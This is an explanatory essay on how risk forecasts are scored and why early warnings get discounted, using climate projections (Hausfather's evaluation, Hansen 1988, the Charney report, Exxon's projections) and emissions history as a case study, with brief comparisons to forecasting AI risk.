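# Why early forecasts of slow-building risks get discounted, and whether AI differs

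## What does it mean to forecast a risk well, or to discount a forecast?

Risk forecasting means estimating how likely a harm is, how large it would be and when it would come, early enough for people to act. Insurers, weather services and health agencies do this, as do climate scientists studying global warming and a growing number of researchers studying artificial intelligence (AI). A warning can fail because the forecast was poor, or because the people who received a good forecast *discounted* it, meaning they gave it less weight than its evidence supported. Distinguishing these failures requires a few terms, most of them from weather forecasting and statistics.

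### Forecasts and projections

A *forecast* is a statement about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. A *projection* is a conditional forecast of what will happen if certain inputs follow a stated path. Suppose a driver sets off at one o'clock on a 180-mile trip. "At 60 miles an hour it takes three hours" is a projection, while "We'll be there by four" is a forecast, because it includes the driver's guess about traffic. If roadworks hold the car to 45 miles an hour, it arrives at five and the forecast was wrong. The projection was still sound, because the same calculation with the actual speed gives the actual travel time.

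Climate science makes the same distinction. In the glossary of its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate prediction or forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state over a season, a year or a decade. It defines a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, based on assumptions about economies and technologies "that may or may not be realized". According to IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a guide for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody brands it "most likely". A newspaper that prints the highest-emissions projection as the expected future has therefore made its own forecast, even if it changes none of the numbers.

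Whether a number is a forecast or a projection can change how its error should be judged. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, projects federal revenue on the assumption that current laws and tariffs stay in place. CBO's *Budgetary Outcomes Under Alternative Assumptions About Spending and Revenues* describes these projections as "not intended to be a forecast of budgetary outcomes". In January 2025 CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for that fiscal year, and the actual figure was $195 billion. A forecast would have been wrong by a factor of two and a half, but the gap is little evidence against CBO's method of projection, because almost all of it came from tariffs that the government raised after CBO had finished its calculations.

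The fair way to test a projection is to replace its assumed inputs with the actual ones and see how much error remains. CBO (2026) does something close to this when it reviews its own accuracy, by removing the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed after the projection. Anyone with a bad model can blame the inputs, so the test is credible only when someone calculates how much of the error the changed inputs explain, as CBO does, instead of asserting that they explain all of it.

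A policymaker needs both projections and forecasts, because a projection alone doesn't show how likely its conditions are, and a forecast alone doesn't show what anyone could do about the outcome. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this limitation of forecasts as one reason why decision-makers have made little use of them. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns almost nothing about whether a given policy would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, which amounts to asking for projections with probabilities attached.

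### Scoring a probability

One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. When a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the day should still stay dry three times in ten, so probabilities have to be tested over many forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 40% of them, the forecaster has been overstating the chance of rain.

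Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day and is also perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the days, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart also cite an older mathematical result showing that a simple procedure can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of weather.

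A better measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a 70% forecast of rain:

- it rains: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- it stays dry: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, where zero is perfect and lower is better. Foster and Hart show that this average is exactly the sum of the calibration error and a second part they call refinement. Refinement measures how well the forecaster has sorted the days into groups with similar outcomes, which reflects knowledge of the weather.

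The Brier score gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, calls such scores *strictly proper*. If a scientist thinks a flood has a 70% chance but announces 90% to be heard, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 she would expect if she said 70%. Exaggeration may win attention for one warning, but over a career it worsens a forecaster's record.

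A raw Brier score is still hard to read, because some things are easier to forecast than others. In a desert, anyone who says "no rain" every day will score close to zero. Where rain falls like the toss of a fair coin, nobody can do better than about 0.25 in the long run. The *skill score* deals with this by comparing the forecaster with a simple rule:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ rule's error)

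A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the rule, and a negative skill is worse than the rule. The table uses the earlier example of a place where it rains every other day. It adds a third forecaster, taken from Foster and Hart, who gives a 75% chance of rain on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones.

| Forecast on wet days / dry days | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill against "50% every day" | Skill against "same as yesterday" |
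|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The third forecaster is the only one who fails a calibration test, but is still a far better guide than the second. The last two columns also show that a skill score means little unless the reader knows which rule the forecaster is being compared with. The forecaster who says 50% every day scores zero against one rule but 0.75 against the other, because the second rule is wrong every day in this odd climate.

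The same formula works for quantities. If a model projects 0.8 degrees of warming, the rule projects no change, and the world warms by 1.0 degree, the model's error is 0.2 degrees and the rule's is 1.0. The model's skill is therefore 0.8.

Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires many outcomes. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are trying to date a one-time event. Sarma and colleagues define AGI roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, and it had not arrived when their report appeared. Most older predictions about it were informal, with vague targets and no systematic record. Many of today's forecasters have good records on short-range, sharply defined questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that their calibration may not carry over to long-range, vaguer ones.

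### Three ways to discount a warning

Suppose an engineer tells a town council that water is seeping through the old dam above the town. She estimates a 20% chance that the dam will fail in about thirty years. A collapse would do £200 million of damage, and a repair costs £10 million now. The expected damage is 20% of £200 million, or £40 million, so the repair looks cheap. The council still rejects it, and could have reached that decision in any of three ways.

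Perhaps the members doubt the engineer's probability because they think engineers always expect the worst, and they put the chance at 2% instead. The expected damage then falls to £4 million, less than the price of the repair. Evidence about the probability would help, such as a second inspection or the engineer's record on other dams, scored as above.

The council might instead accept the 20% but value the harm less because it is thirty years away. If they mark down future costs by 5% a year (their *discount rate*), £40 million of expected damage counts as a little over £9 million today, slightly less than the repair would cost. At 4%, the repair would be worth its cost. A second inspection would waste money, because nobody disputes the engineer's figure. The argument has to be about the discount rate and how much the people who will live below the dam in thirty years should count.

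People may also believe a forecast, care about the harm and still do nothing. For example, officials may accept that a dam could fail but not act because it belongs to the county, this year's budget is full, and there is an election in the spring. The remedy in such cases is to make someone responsible for the problem, fund the work and set a deadline. Further study could prolong the delay by giving them another reason to wait.

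These routes can combine. A council would still repair the dam if it only halved the probability, or if it accepted the 20% and discounted at 3%. If it halved the probability and discounted at 3%, it would value the expected damage at about £8 million and vote no, though neither step looks outrageous.

Max Bazerman of Harvard University sorts failures in a similar way. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) defines a "predictable surprise" as an event that catches leaders off guard although they had the information to see it coming. To avoid one, leaders have to recognise the threat, prioritise it over other business and mobilise resources. Bazerman thought the US government had failed on climate mostly by not prioritising it, and that its professed doubts about the science were political cover. Whether or not he was right about that administration, the reason people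 give for ignoring a warning may not be their real one, which makes the failure harder to diagnose. One check is to ask what they would do if the doubt went away.

Doubting a warning doesn't always mean discounting it. If the engineer has condemned forty dams and all forty are still sound after the dates she gave, an estimate of 2% may be too high. Statisticians would judge the strength of her warning by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable such a warning is if the dam is failing than if it isn't. A modest discount rate is not a mistake in itself either. To show that people discounted a warning, a critic has to show that they gave it less weight than the evidence supported.

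### What makes a risk slow-building

The dam is a *slow-building risk* for three reasons. First, the harm accumulates, because each year's seepage permanently removes a little more soil. Second, the early signs are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the leak grows by one litre a minute each year, and wet and dry seasons move the reading by ten litres a minute either way, the total rise after a decade is no bigger than one wet season's swing. Third, the benefit of acting comes much later, because the council spends money this year to prevent a collapse decades from now.

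Climate change has all three, and climate scientists have names for some of them. The IPCC counts a change as *detected* when the likelihood that it arose by chance from the climate's internal variability is small, for example below 10%. Individuals have no such test, and *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* (Weber, 2010) describes gradual change in average conditions as hard to detect and track accurately from personal experience. The IPCC also uses the term *commitment* for further change that inertia has already made unavoidable. Even if the composition of the atmosphere stayed fixed from today, the climate would keep changing because the oceans respond slowly. Anyone who waits for unmistakable signs before acting will therefore face more harm than those signs show.

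A risk that builds slowly can still end suddenly, as when a dam that has leaked for thirty years fails in an afternoon. In *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*, the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) describes such risks as "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts" and warns that they can end in an abrupt shift from one state to another.

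Scholars of crisis management have a related idea, the *creeping crisis*. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) contrasts it with fast-burning crises, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, which have a clear beginning and end. A creeping crisis evolves over time and space, produces precursor events, attracts attention on and off, and gets an insufficient response from the authorities. This definition is awkward for studying whether people neglect slow-building risks, because it includes neglect. The three features of the dam leave that question open. Two other observations in the paper are still useful. Officials who deal with a symptom can lose sight of the cause, as when the council patches a damp spot and relaxes. Slowness is also relative, since the paper counts COVID-19 as a creeping crisis even though it crossed the world in months, not decades.

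People who warn about AI often compare it with climate change because climate experts described the harm decades before governments confronted it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) says a delay that long could be too long for AI. But AI may not be a slow-building risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likens climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which AI advances gradually, and suggests that advanced AI may be less forgiving. Sarma and colleagues report a view that using AI to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, inside laboratories where outsiders would see little of it.

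## How well did early climate projections hold up?

People who treat climate change as a precedent for AI usually assume that the early climate projections were accurate. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest test of that assumption. It compares projections of global average surface temperature published since 1970 with the temperatures that followed each one's publication, up to 2017 or the year the projection ended.

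Modellers often test a model by having it reproduce past temperatures, but they already know those temperatures and may adjust the model to fit them. The comparison used only years after the projections were made, which avoids this problem because a modeller in 1970 could not have adjusted a model to fit temperatures in 1990.

### Seventeen projections

The researchers looked for papers that projected temperatures over time and gave the carbon dioxide (CO2) concentrations behind those projections. Eleven papers qualified, and they yielded 14 projections because some included several scenarios. The IPCC's reports of 1990, 1996 and 2001 supplied three more.

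Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming over time, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. A projection covering a short period can match in this sense without being very accurate, because natural ups and downs in temperature make the interval wide.

The projections had an average skill score of 0.69 measured against the assumption that temperature would not change, which means their errors were a little under a third as large as the errors from that assumption. A score of about 0.7 is more impressive for a 1972 projection than for a 1996 one. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, and anyone who extended that trend would have done worse than by assuming no change. By the 1990s the world was plainly warming,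 and extending the trend would have beaten the no-change assumption without a climate model.

### Separating physics from emissions

Like CBO's revenue projections, a temperature projection can miss because the model is wrong or because its inputs are, and here the main inputs are emissions. Climate scientists express the combined push from greenhouse gases and other drivers as *forcing*, the change in Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues used it to separate the two errors without rerunning the old models. For each projection they calculated an *implied transient climate response* (implied TCR), which is roughly the warming to expect by the time CO2 has gradually doubled:

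implied TCR = 3.7 × (warming ÷ rise in forcing)

Implied TCR is the warming per watt of forcing multiplied by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from doubling CO2. If a model projects 0.9°C of warming from a 1.5-watt rise in forcing, that is 0.6°C per watt, or an implied TCR of 2.2°C. If forcing then rises by only 1.0 watt and the world warms by 0.6°C, the projection was 50% too warm. But the real world's implied TCR is also 2.2°C, so all of the error came from the assumed emissions.

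The researchers fitted a line through all the years instead of using two end points. They also accounted for uncertainty in the real-world figures. Nobody knows exactly how much forcing has grown, mainly because the cooling effect of aerosols, fine particles from pollution, is uncertain. The researchers therefore combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of past forcing and checked whether each projection's implied TCR fell within the resulting uncertainty range.

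On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. The average skill score stayed at 0.69 because the correction raised some scores and lowered others. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection dropped from 0.91 to 0.41. Like several models of its time, it ignored the heat that the oceans absorb, so it projected too much warming for a given forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, so its forcing was too small, and the two mistakes cancelled. J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection did well on both measures, but Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers who did the scoring, calls its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous" in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019).

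### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published three scenarios in 1988, the year he testified to the US Congress about global warming. Scenario A assumed emissions that were bound to end up too high, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. They described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three", which made it close to a forecast.

Scenario B was a poor forecast, overestimating the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons. Halocarbons include the chlorofluorocarbons that governments agreed to limit in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

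Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. Correcting for forcing removes roughly three-fifths of the error. The remaining error is within the uncertainty of the observations, which is all Hausfather and colleagues mean when they call Scenario B consistent with the observations.

| Projection | Skill on warming | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
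|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The method is unreliable for Scenario C, in which forcing stayed roughly flat after 2000. Because oceans warm slowly, the planet keeps warming for years after forcing stops rising. Dividing that warming by a small change in forcing gives a misleadingly high response.

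Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and critic of how climate modellers check their work, commented under Schmidt's article that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". He agreed that it made no sense to blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but thought the forecasts should be judged by a plain comparison with temperature. That is the right test for an official in 1988 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be. The corrected figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the same model on a different emissions path.

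The IPCC's 1990 report had a similar problem. It projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade under business as usual. Roy Spencer (2026), in *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, puts the observed rate at 0.205°C per decade, and as a prominent critic of the models he has no reason to bias it in their favour. The projected rate was nearly 50% higher than that, so a Concord Monitor opinion column marking the report's 36th year was too generous in finding that the 1990 figure had "held up remarkably well". However, the report also assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did.

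### Did scientists in the 1970s predict cooling?

The 1971 projection by S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which showed far too little warming, has the lowest score in the table. Schmidt attributes the error mainly to two omissions in their account of how the atmosphere absorbs heat and sunlight. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his 1981 projection with Starley Thompson scored 0.76.

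Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper is better known for its calculation that a fourfold increase in aerosols could be enough to trigger an ice age. People who doubt climate projections often cite such work as proof that scientists in the 1970s agreed that the world was about to cool, and then changed their minds.

Peterson, Connolley and Fleck searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate change over the coming decades or century for *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008). They found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that were neutral. The warming papers also received far more citations by 1983, with 2,043 compared with 325 for the cooling papers.

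These counts need some care because the three authors sorted the papers themselves. They counted a paper as a warming paper even if it only estimated the effect of doubling CO2 and did not say what temperature would do next, so not all 44 are forecasts. But the margin is wide, and when researchers surveyed 24 leading climatologists in 1977, just after a harsh American winter, the group also leaned towards slight warming.

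The myth has some basis in fact. Mitchell's temperature records showed cooling from the 1940s, though later work found that it was largely confined to the Northern Hemisphere. In 1975, *Newsweek* ran an article called "The cooling world", and the *New York Times* published one headline about possible major cooling and another about a warming trend, so readers who relied on the press had good reason to be confused.

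Selective quotation also distorted the record of early projections. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end. He left out that the report put the next glacial age some 20,000 years away. The report also said it was possible, "or even likely", that human activity had already changed the climate's course.

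### Temperatures since 2017

In 2013 the IPCC judged that the average temperature in 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7°C higher than in 1986–2005. About half of the forecast period has now passed. Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* reported that 2016–2022 fell in the middle to warmer half of this range, and that 2023 would be near the top.

Later years have been hotter. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, the world was 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times in 2024 and 1.39°C warmer in 2025. In 2013 the IPCC put its 1986–2005 baseline at 0.61°C above the late nineteenth century. Subtracting that puts 2024 and 2025 at 0.89°C and 0.78°C above the baseline, both higher than the range.

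Single years are a poor test of a 20-year average, and El Niño, a natural warm phase in the Pacific, raised the 2024 figure. The decade from 2016 to 2025 averaged 1.26°C, or 0.65°C above the baseline, which is inside the range. But the second decade will probably be warmer. Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity is warming the planet by 0.27°C per decade. They attribute the fast warming to record emissions and a weakening of the cooling effect of aerosols. If warming continues at that rate, the 20-year average will be about 0.79°C above the baseline. Climate Lab Book notes that scientists have since revised the baseline upwards, which would bring the result closer to 0.7°C. Either way, the IPCC's range looks more likely to prove slightly too low than too high.

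This acceleration also makes older projections look more accurate than they were. In January 2026 RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, found observed temperatures "just a little below Scenario B". Hansen's model explains only part of this match, since Scenario B assumed a different mix of gases from the one that occurred.

The latest generation of models has erred in the other direction. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that, on average, they show about 25% more warming since 1970 than thermometers do. Some of them respond much more strongly to CO2 than earlier models did. Earlier IPCC reports had simply averaged the models, but the 2021 report produced its own assessed projections. Modellers ran the latest models around 2020, so most of the mismatch is in years that had already happened. These newer, more detailed models were a worse guide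 to average temperature than many simple ones from the 1970s.

Hausfather and colleagues tested only the average surface temperature, so their work cannot address Spencer's larger complaint. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* he argues that models predict too much warming in the air high above the tropics. He also points out that models' estimates of the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases have differed by a factor of three for over 30 years. These are fair reasons not to assume that a model with a good record on one quantity will do well on others.

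### Sea level and Arctic ice

Sea level is harder to project because it depends on how fast the oceans expand as they warm and how fast glaciers and ice sheets lose ice. The IPCC's 1990 report projected 18 centimetres of rise by 2030 under business as usual, with a range of 8 to 29. The central figure is about 4.5 millimetres a year, and satellites have measured a little over 3.

The IPCC's 1996 report did much better. It projected almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9, according to a 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues (Tulane University, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*).

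The parts of that projection were less accurate than the total. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. If the total was only about 1 centimetre short, the other contributions must have been about 1 centimetre too high. The 1996 best estimate for 2100 was a rise of 49 centimetres, with Antarctica contributing minus 1, according to a table in the IPCC's 2001 *Working Group I* report. The IPCC expected Antarctica to gain ice over the century and so lower the sea slightly. As with Mitchell's temperature projection, errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, which made the result look better than the understanding behind it.

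Later projections of sea-level rise were too low. The IPCC's 2001 report projected less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Church and colleagues (2013) confirmed that the observed rise had exceeded the 2001 and 2007 projections. By then, models came within 20% of the observed rise, and within about 10% once the researchers added the measured losses from ice sheets. The regional projections in the IPCC's 2013 report have done well so far. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that they agreed with satellite measurements across 96% of the ocean's area, with some regions projected too high and others too low.

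Projections of Arctic sea ice were also too optimistic. In 2007 the summer ice shrank below anything in the models used for that year's IPCC report, and in 2012 it set a new record low. RealClimate found in 2025 that successive generations of models had moved from "much too stable" to "about right". But some scientists were too pessimistic. Peter Wadhams and Wieslaw Maslowski extended the downward curve and predicted that the summer ice would soon be gone, but it survived the 2010s. Schmidt objected at the time that their method had no physical basis.

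### Do scientists understate bad news?

The misses on ice and sea level persuaded some researchers that climate scientists are habitually too cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, called this "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Earlier reviews of IPCC projections had mostly found either no bias or under-prediction, and the paper added two case histories based partly on interviews.

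In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspaper commentators accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by several metres if it collapsed. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers saw parts of it changing much faster than the available models could explain. The report's sea-level chapter deliberately left out any such acceleration and gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat about the omission. Soon afterwards, several individual scientists gave estimates of up to two metres.

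The interviews offer more direct evidence that scientists held back. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that IPCC scientists' best guesses for many scenarios were worse than the ones they published. This is one man's account of his colleagues' private views, which a comparison of projections with outcomes could not have revealed.

Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, found the thesis unconvincing. He thought the ice-sheet case showed a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe, rather than a fear of drama. He also cited dramatic claims by scientists that proved wrong, including a 2008 forecast of imminent cooling. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that these scientists were exceptions. He argued that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule and public attacks, and that consensus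 reports drift towards what everyone can accept.

The temperature record is evidence against the idea that projections were generally too low. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction, and the 1990 IPCC report overestimated both temperature and sea level. The under-predictions are concentrated where models lacked a process, such as fast-moving ice, which fits Schmidt's explanation better than Rahmstorf's. Rahmstorf may still be right about how a committee behaves when there is little evidence.

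The effect on a reader is similar whichever of them is right. When scientists leave a process out of a total because they cannot calculate it, they in practice set its contribution close to zero. A planner who copied the 2007 range without the caveat would have treated the most dangerous possibility as ruled out.

### What a reader could have known in 1979 and 1990

None of these scores existed when they would have been most useful, because warming takes decades to stand out clearly from natural variation. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to draw much of a conclusion. In 1979 the oldest projection they scored was only nine years old, and the world had recently seemed to be cooling.

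The White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far to trust the warnings about CO2, and in July 1979 nine scientists under Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met for five days to answer. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, better known as the Charney report, estimated that doubling CO2 would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. The IPCC's 2021 report gave the same central figure with a narrower range.

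The group offered a projection, not a forecast. It said it was not competent to predict how human society would behave, and noted how much the date when CO2 levels would double depended on this. If fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year, they would double by about 2030. At 2% growth, doubling would take another 15 to 20 years, and with no growth it would not happen until well into the twenty-second century.

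The projections had no track record, but a reader could still have examined the reasons behind them. The group put the extra heating from doubled CO2 at about 4 watts per square metre, and was confident of this to within 25% because laboratory measurements supported the method. It searched for an overlooked effect that could cancel the warming and found none, and none of the models it reviewed gave negligible warming. The models had also passed one real test in 1978, when Hansen and colleagues fed the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali into a model and reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed.

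The group also said it could not tell which regions would change most. It thought it quite possible that the deeper ocean would absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades.

By 1990 the world was visibly warming again, as the 1970s projections had implied. Scientists at the oil company Exxon had privately made similar projections. Readers at the time would have been right to expect substantial warming, but could not have known that the figures for the warming rate and sea-level rise in the IPCC's new report were too high.

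The Charney group expected the ocean to delay warming, and that delay is one source of what the IPCC now calls commitment. The meteorologist Verner Suomi warned in his foreword to the report that, because of the delay, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The air held about 334 parts per million of CO2 when the group met, and holds about 429 in 2026.

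## Why did climate policy lag behind the projections?

The US government first heard about the risk of warming in 1965, and by 1990 governments had good reason to expect substantial warming. Yet the world burns far more fossil fuel today than it did in 1990. An explanation has to fit the dates of the whole delay, and some popular ones account for only part of it.

### What governments heard and did

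In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers sent him a report on pollution with a section on CO2. They expected atmospheric CO2 to rise by about a quarter by 2000 and thought this could noticeably change the climate. They did not suggest burning less coal or oil, and the only remedy they discussed was spreading reflective particles over the oceans to send sunlight back into space.

The 1979 Charney report gave the White House an estimate of the warming but no policy advice. In 1983, a second National Academy of Sciences committee, led by the physicist William Nierenberg, broadly accepted that estimate but urged caution rather than panic, and recommended more research instead of a move away from fossil fuels. The Reagan administration then used the committee's findings to play down a more worrying report that the Environmental Protection Agency had published days earlier.

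In June 1988 Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Governments set up the IPCC that year, and in 1992 they agreed a climate convention in Rio de Janeiro. Rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country and lets each one choose its own target.

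The table shows these dates alongside global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement. The figures up to 2015 come from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of CO2. The last figure is a preliminary estimate from *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) by the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers who add up the world's emissions every year.

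| Year | Event | Emissions that year (billion tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Johnson's advisers warn about CO2 | 11.3 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 19.5 |
| 1983 | Nierenberg's committee advises research | 18.9 |
| 1988 | Hansen testifies to the Senate | 21.9 |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 22.7 |
| 1992 | Governments agree the climate convention | 22.5 |
| 1997 | Governments agree the Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 |
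| 2005 | Kyoto comes into force | 29.6 |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | 35.4 |
| 2026 | Latest estimate | 38.2 |

Emissions are nearly 70% higher than in 1990. The 2026 figure subtracts the CO2 that cement slowly reabsorbs and the earlier figures do not, but the difference is less than a billion tonnes. Of all the CO2 that people released from fossil fuels and cement between 1850 and 2024, about 56% came after 1990, the year the IPCC published its first report.

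Emissions rose by 21% between the Kyoto agreement and its entry into force. The industrialised countries as a group cut theirs by 3.3% between 1990 and 2004, but mostly because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed.

Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, grew by 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 and by 0.3% a year in the decade after. Growth in fossil emissions slowed less, and they were still 10% higher in 2025 than in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025).

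Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, though the range given in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) includes a small rise. The article attributes most of the fall to the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use. Peat fires and forest loss in south-east Asia have pushed total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Emissions also dipped when the Soviet Union broke up, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the COVID-19 pandemic, but later rose to new highs each time.

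In his Concord Monitor column, Wes Golomb blames the long rise on a failure of political will, since workable solar and wind power have existed for decades. But that doesn't explain why governments lacked the will. Possible reasons are that companies misled people, each country waited for the others, voters didn't reward action, the science seemed unsettled, or the alternatives cost too much. There is some evidence for each.

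### Organised doubt

Exxon's scientists began warning their managers about global warming in the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes gathered 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers for *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 testable temperature projections. The researchers scored these projections with the method that Hausfather and colleagues had used for the public projections.

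Ten of the company's 16 projections matched the warming that followed, and 12 matched after a correction for forcing. Their average skill score was 0.67, close to the 0.69 for the public projections. The company's scientists also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age, and expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

The projections were no better than anyone else's, and some did well partly by luck. One that Exxon produced in 1982 and marked as proprietary scored 0.82 on warming but only 0.37 on warming per unit of forcing. The numbers from Supran and colleagues support their conclusion that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists.

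In public the company's leaders sounded much less sure. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. That statement is barely compatible with the company's own estimate, because the signal might still have been unclear in 2000. Later statements are harder to defend. In 2007 the company still said on its website that it was very difficult to tell how much of recent climate change people had caused, and in 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed uncertainty about the main causes.

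The paper discloses that Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Their stake matters little for the scores, which anyone can recalculate from the documents, but it matters more for the public statements, because the three researchers chose which to quote from the many a company makes.

The study did not measure how much the doubt delayed policy. Governments did not need Exxon's memos, since the same conclusions were available from Charney, Hansen and the IPCC. Five of the 12 Exxon documents were themselves published scientific papers, including the 1985 one with the highest score, 0.99. If Exxon did damage, it did so by making published science look weaker than it was. Other firms joined in, and in 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against limits on emissions through the 1990s. That campaign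 may explain part of the delay after 1989, especially in the United States, but it can't explain why governments did so little before then.

### Collective action between states

CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose each of ten identical countries can spend £10 billion on cuts that prevent £50 billion of damage, spread evenly over all ten.

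- If one country acts alone, it pays £10 billion, avoids £5 billion of damage and ends up £5 billion worse off.
- If all ten act, each pays £10 billion, avoids £50 billion and gains £40 billion.
- If nine act and one does not, the one that holds back gains £45 billion and pays nothing.

Every country does better if all of them cut emissions than if none do, yet each is better off leaving the cuts to the others. Economists call this a *collective action problem*, and the usual solution is an agreement that makes each country's cuts depend on the others'.

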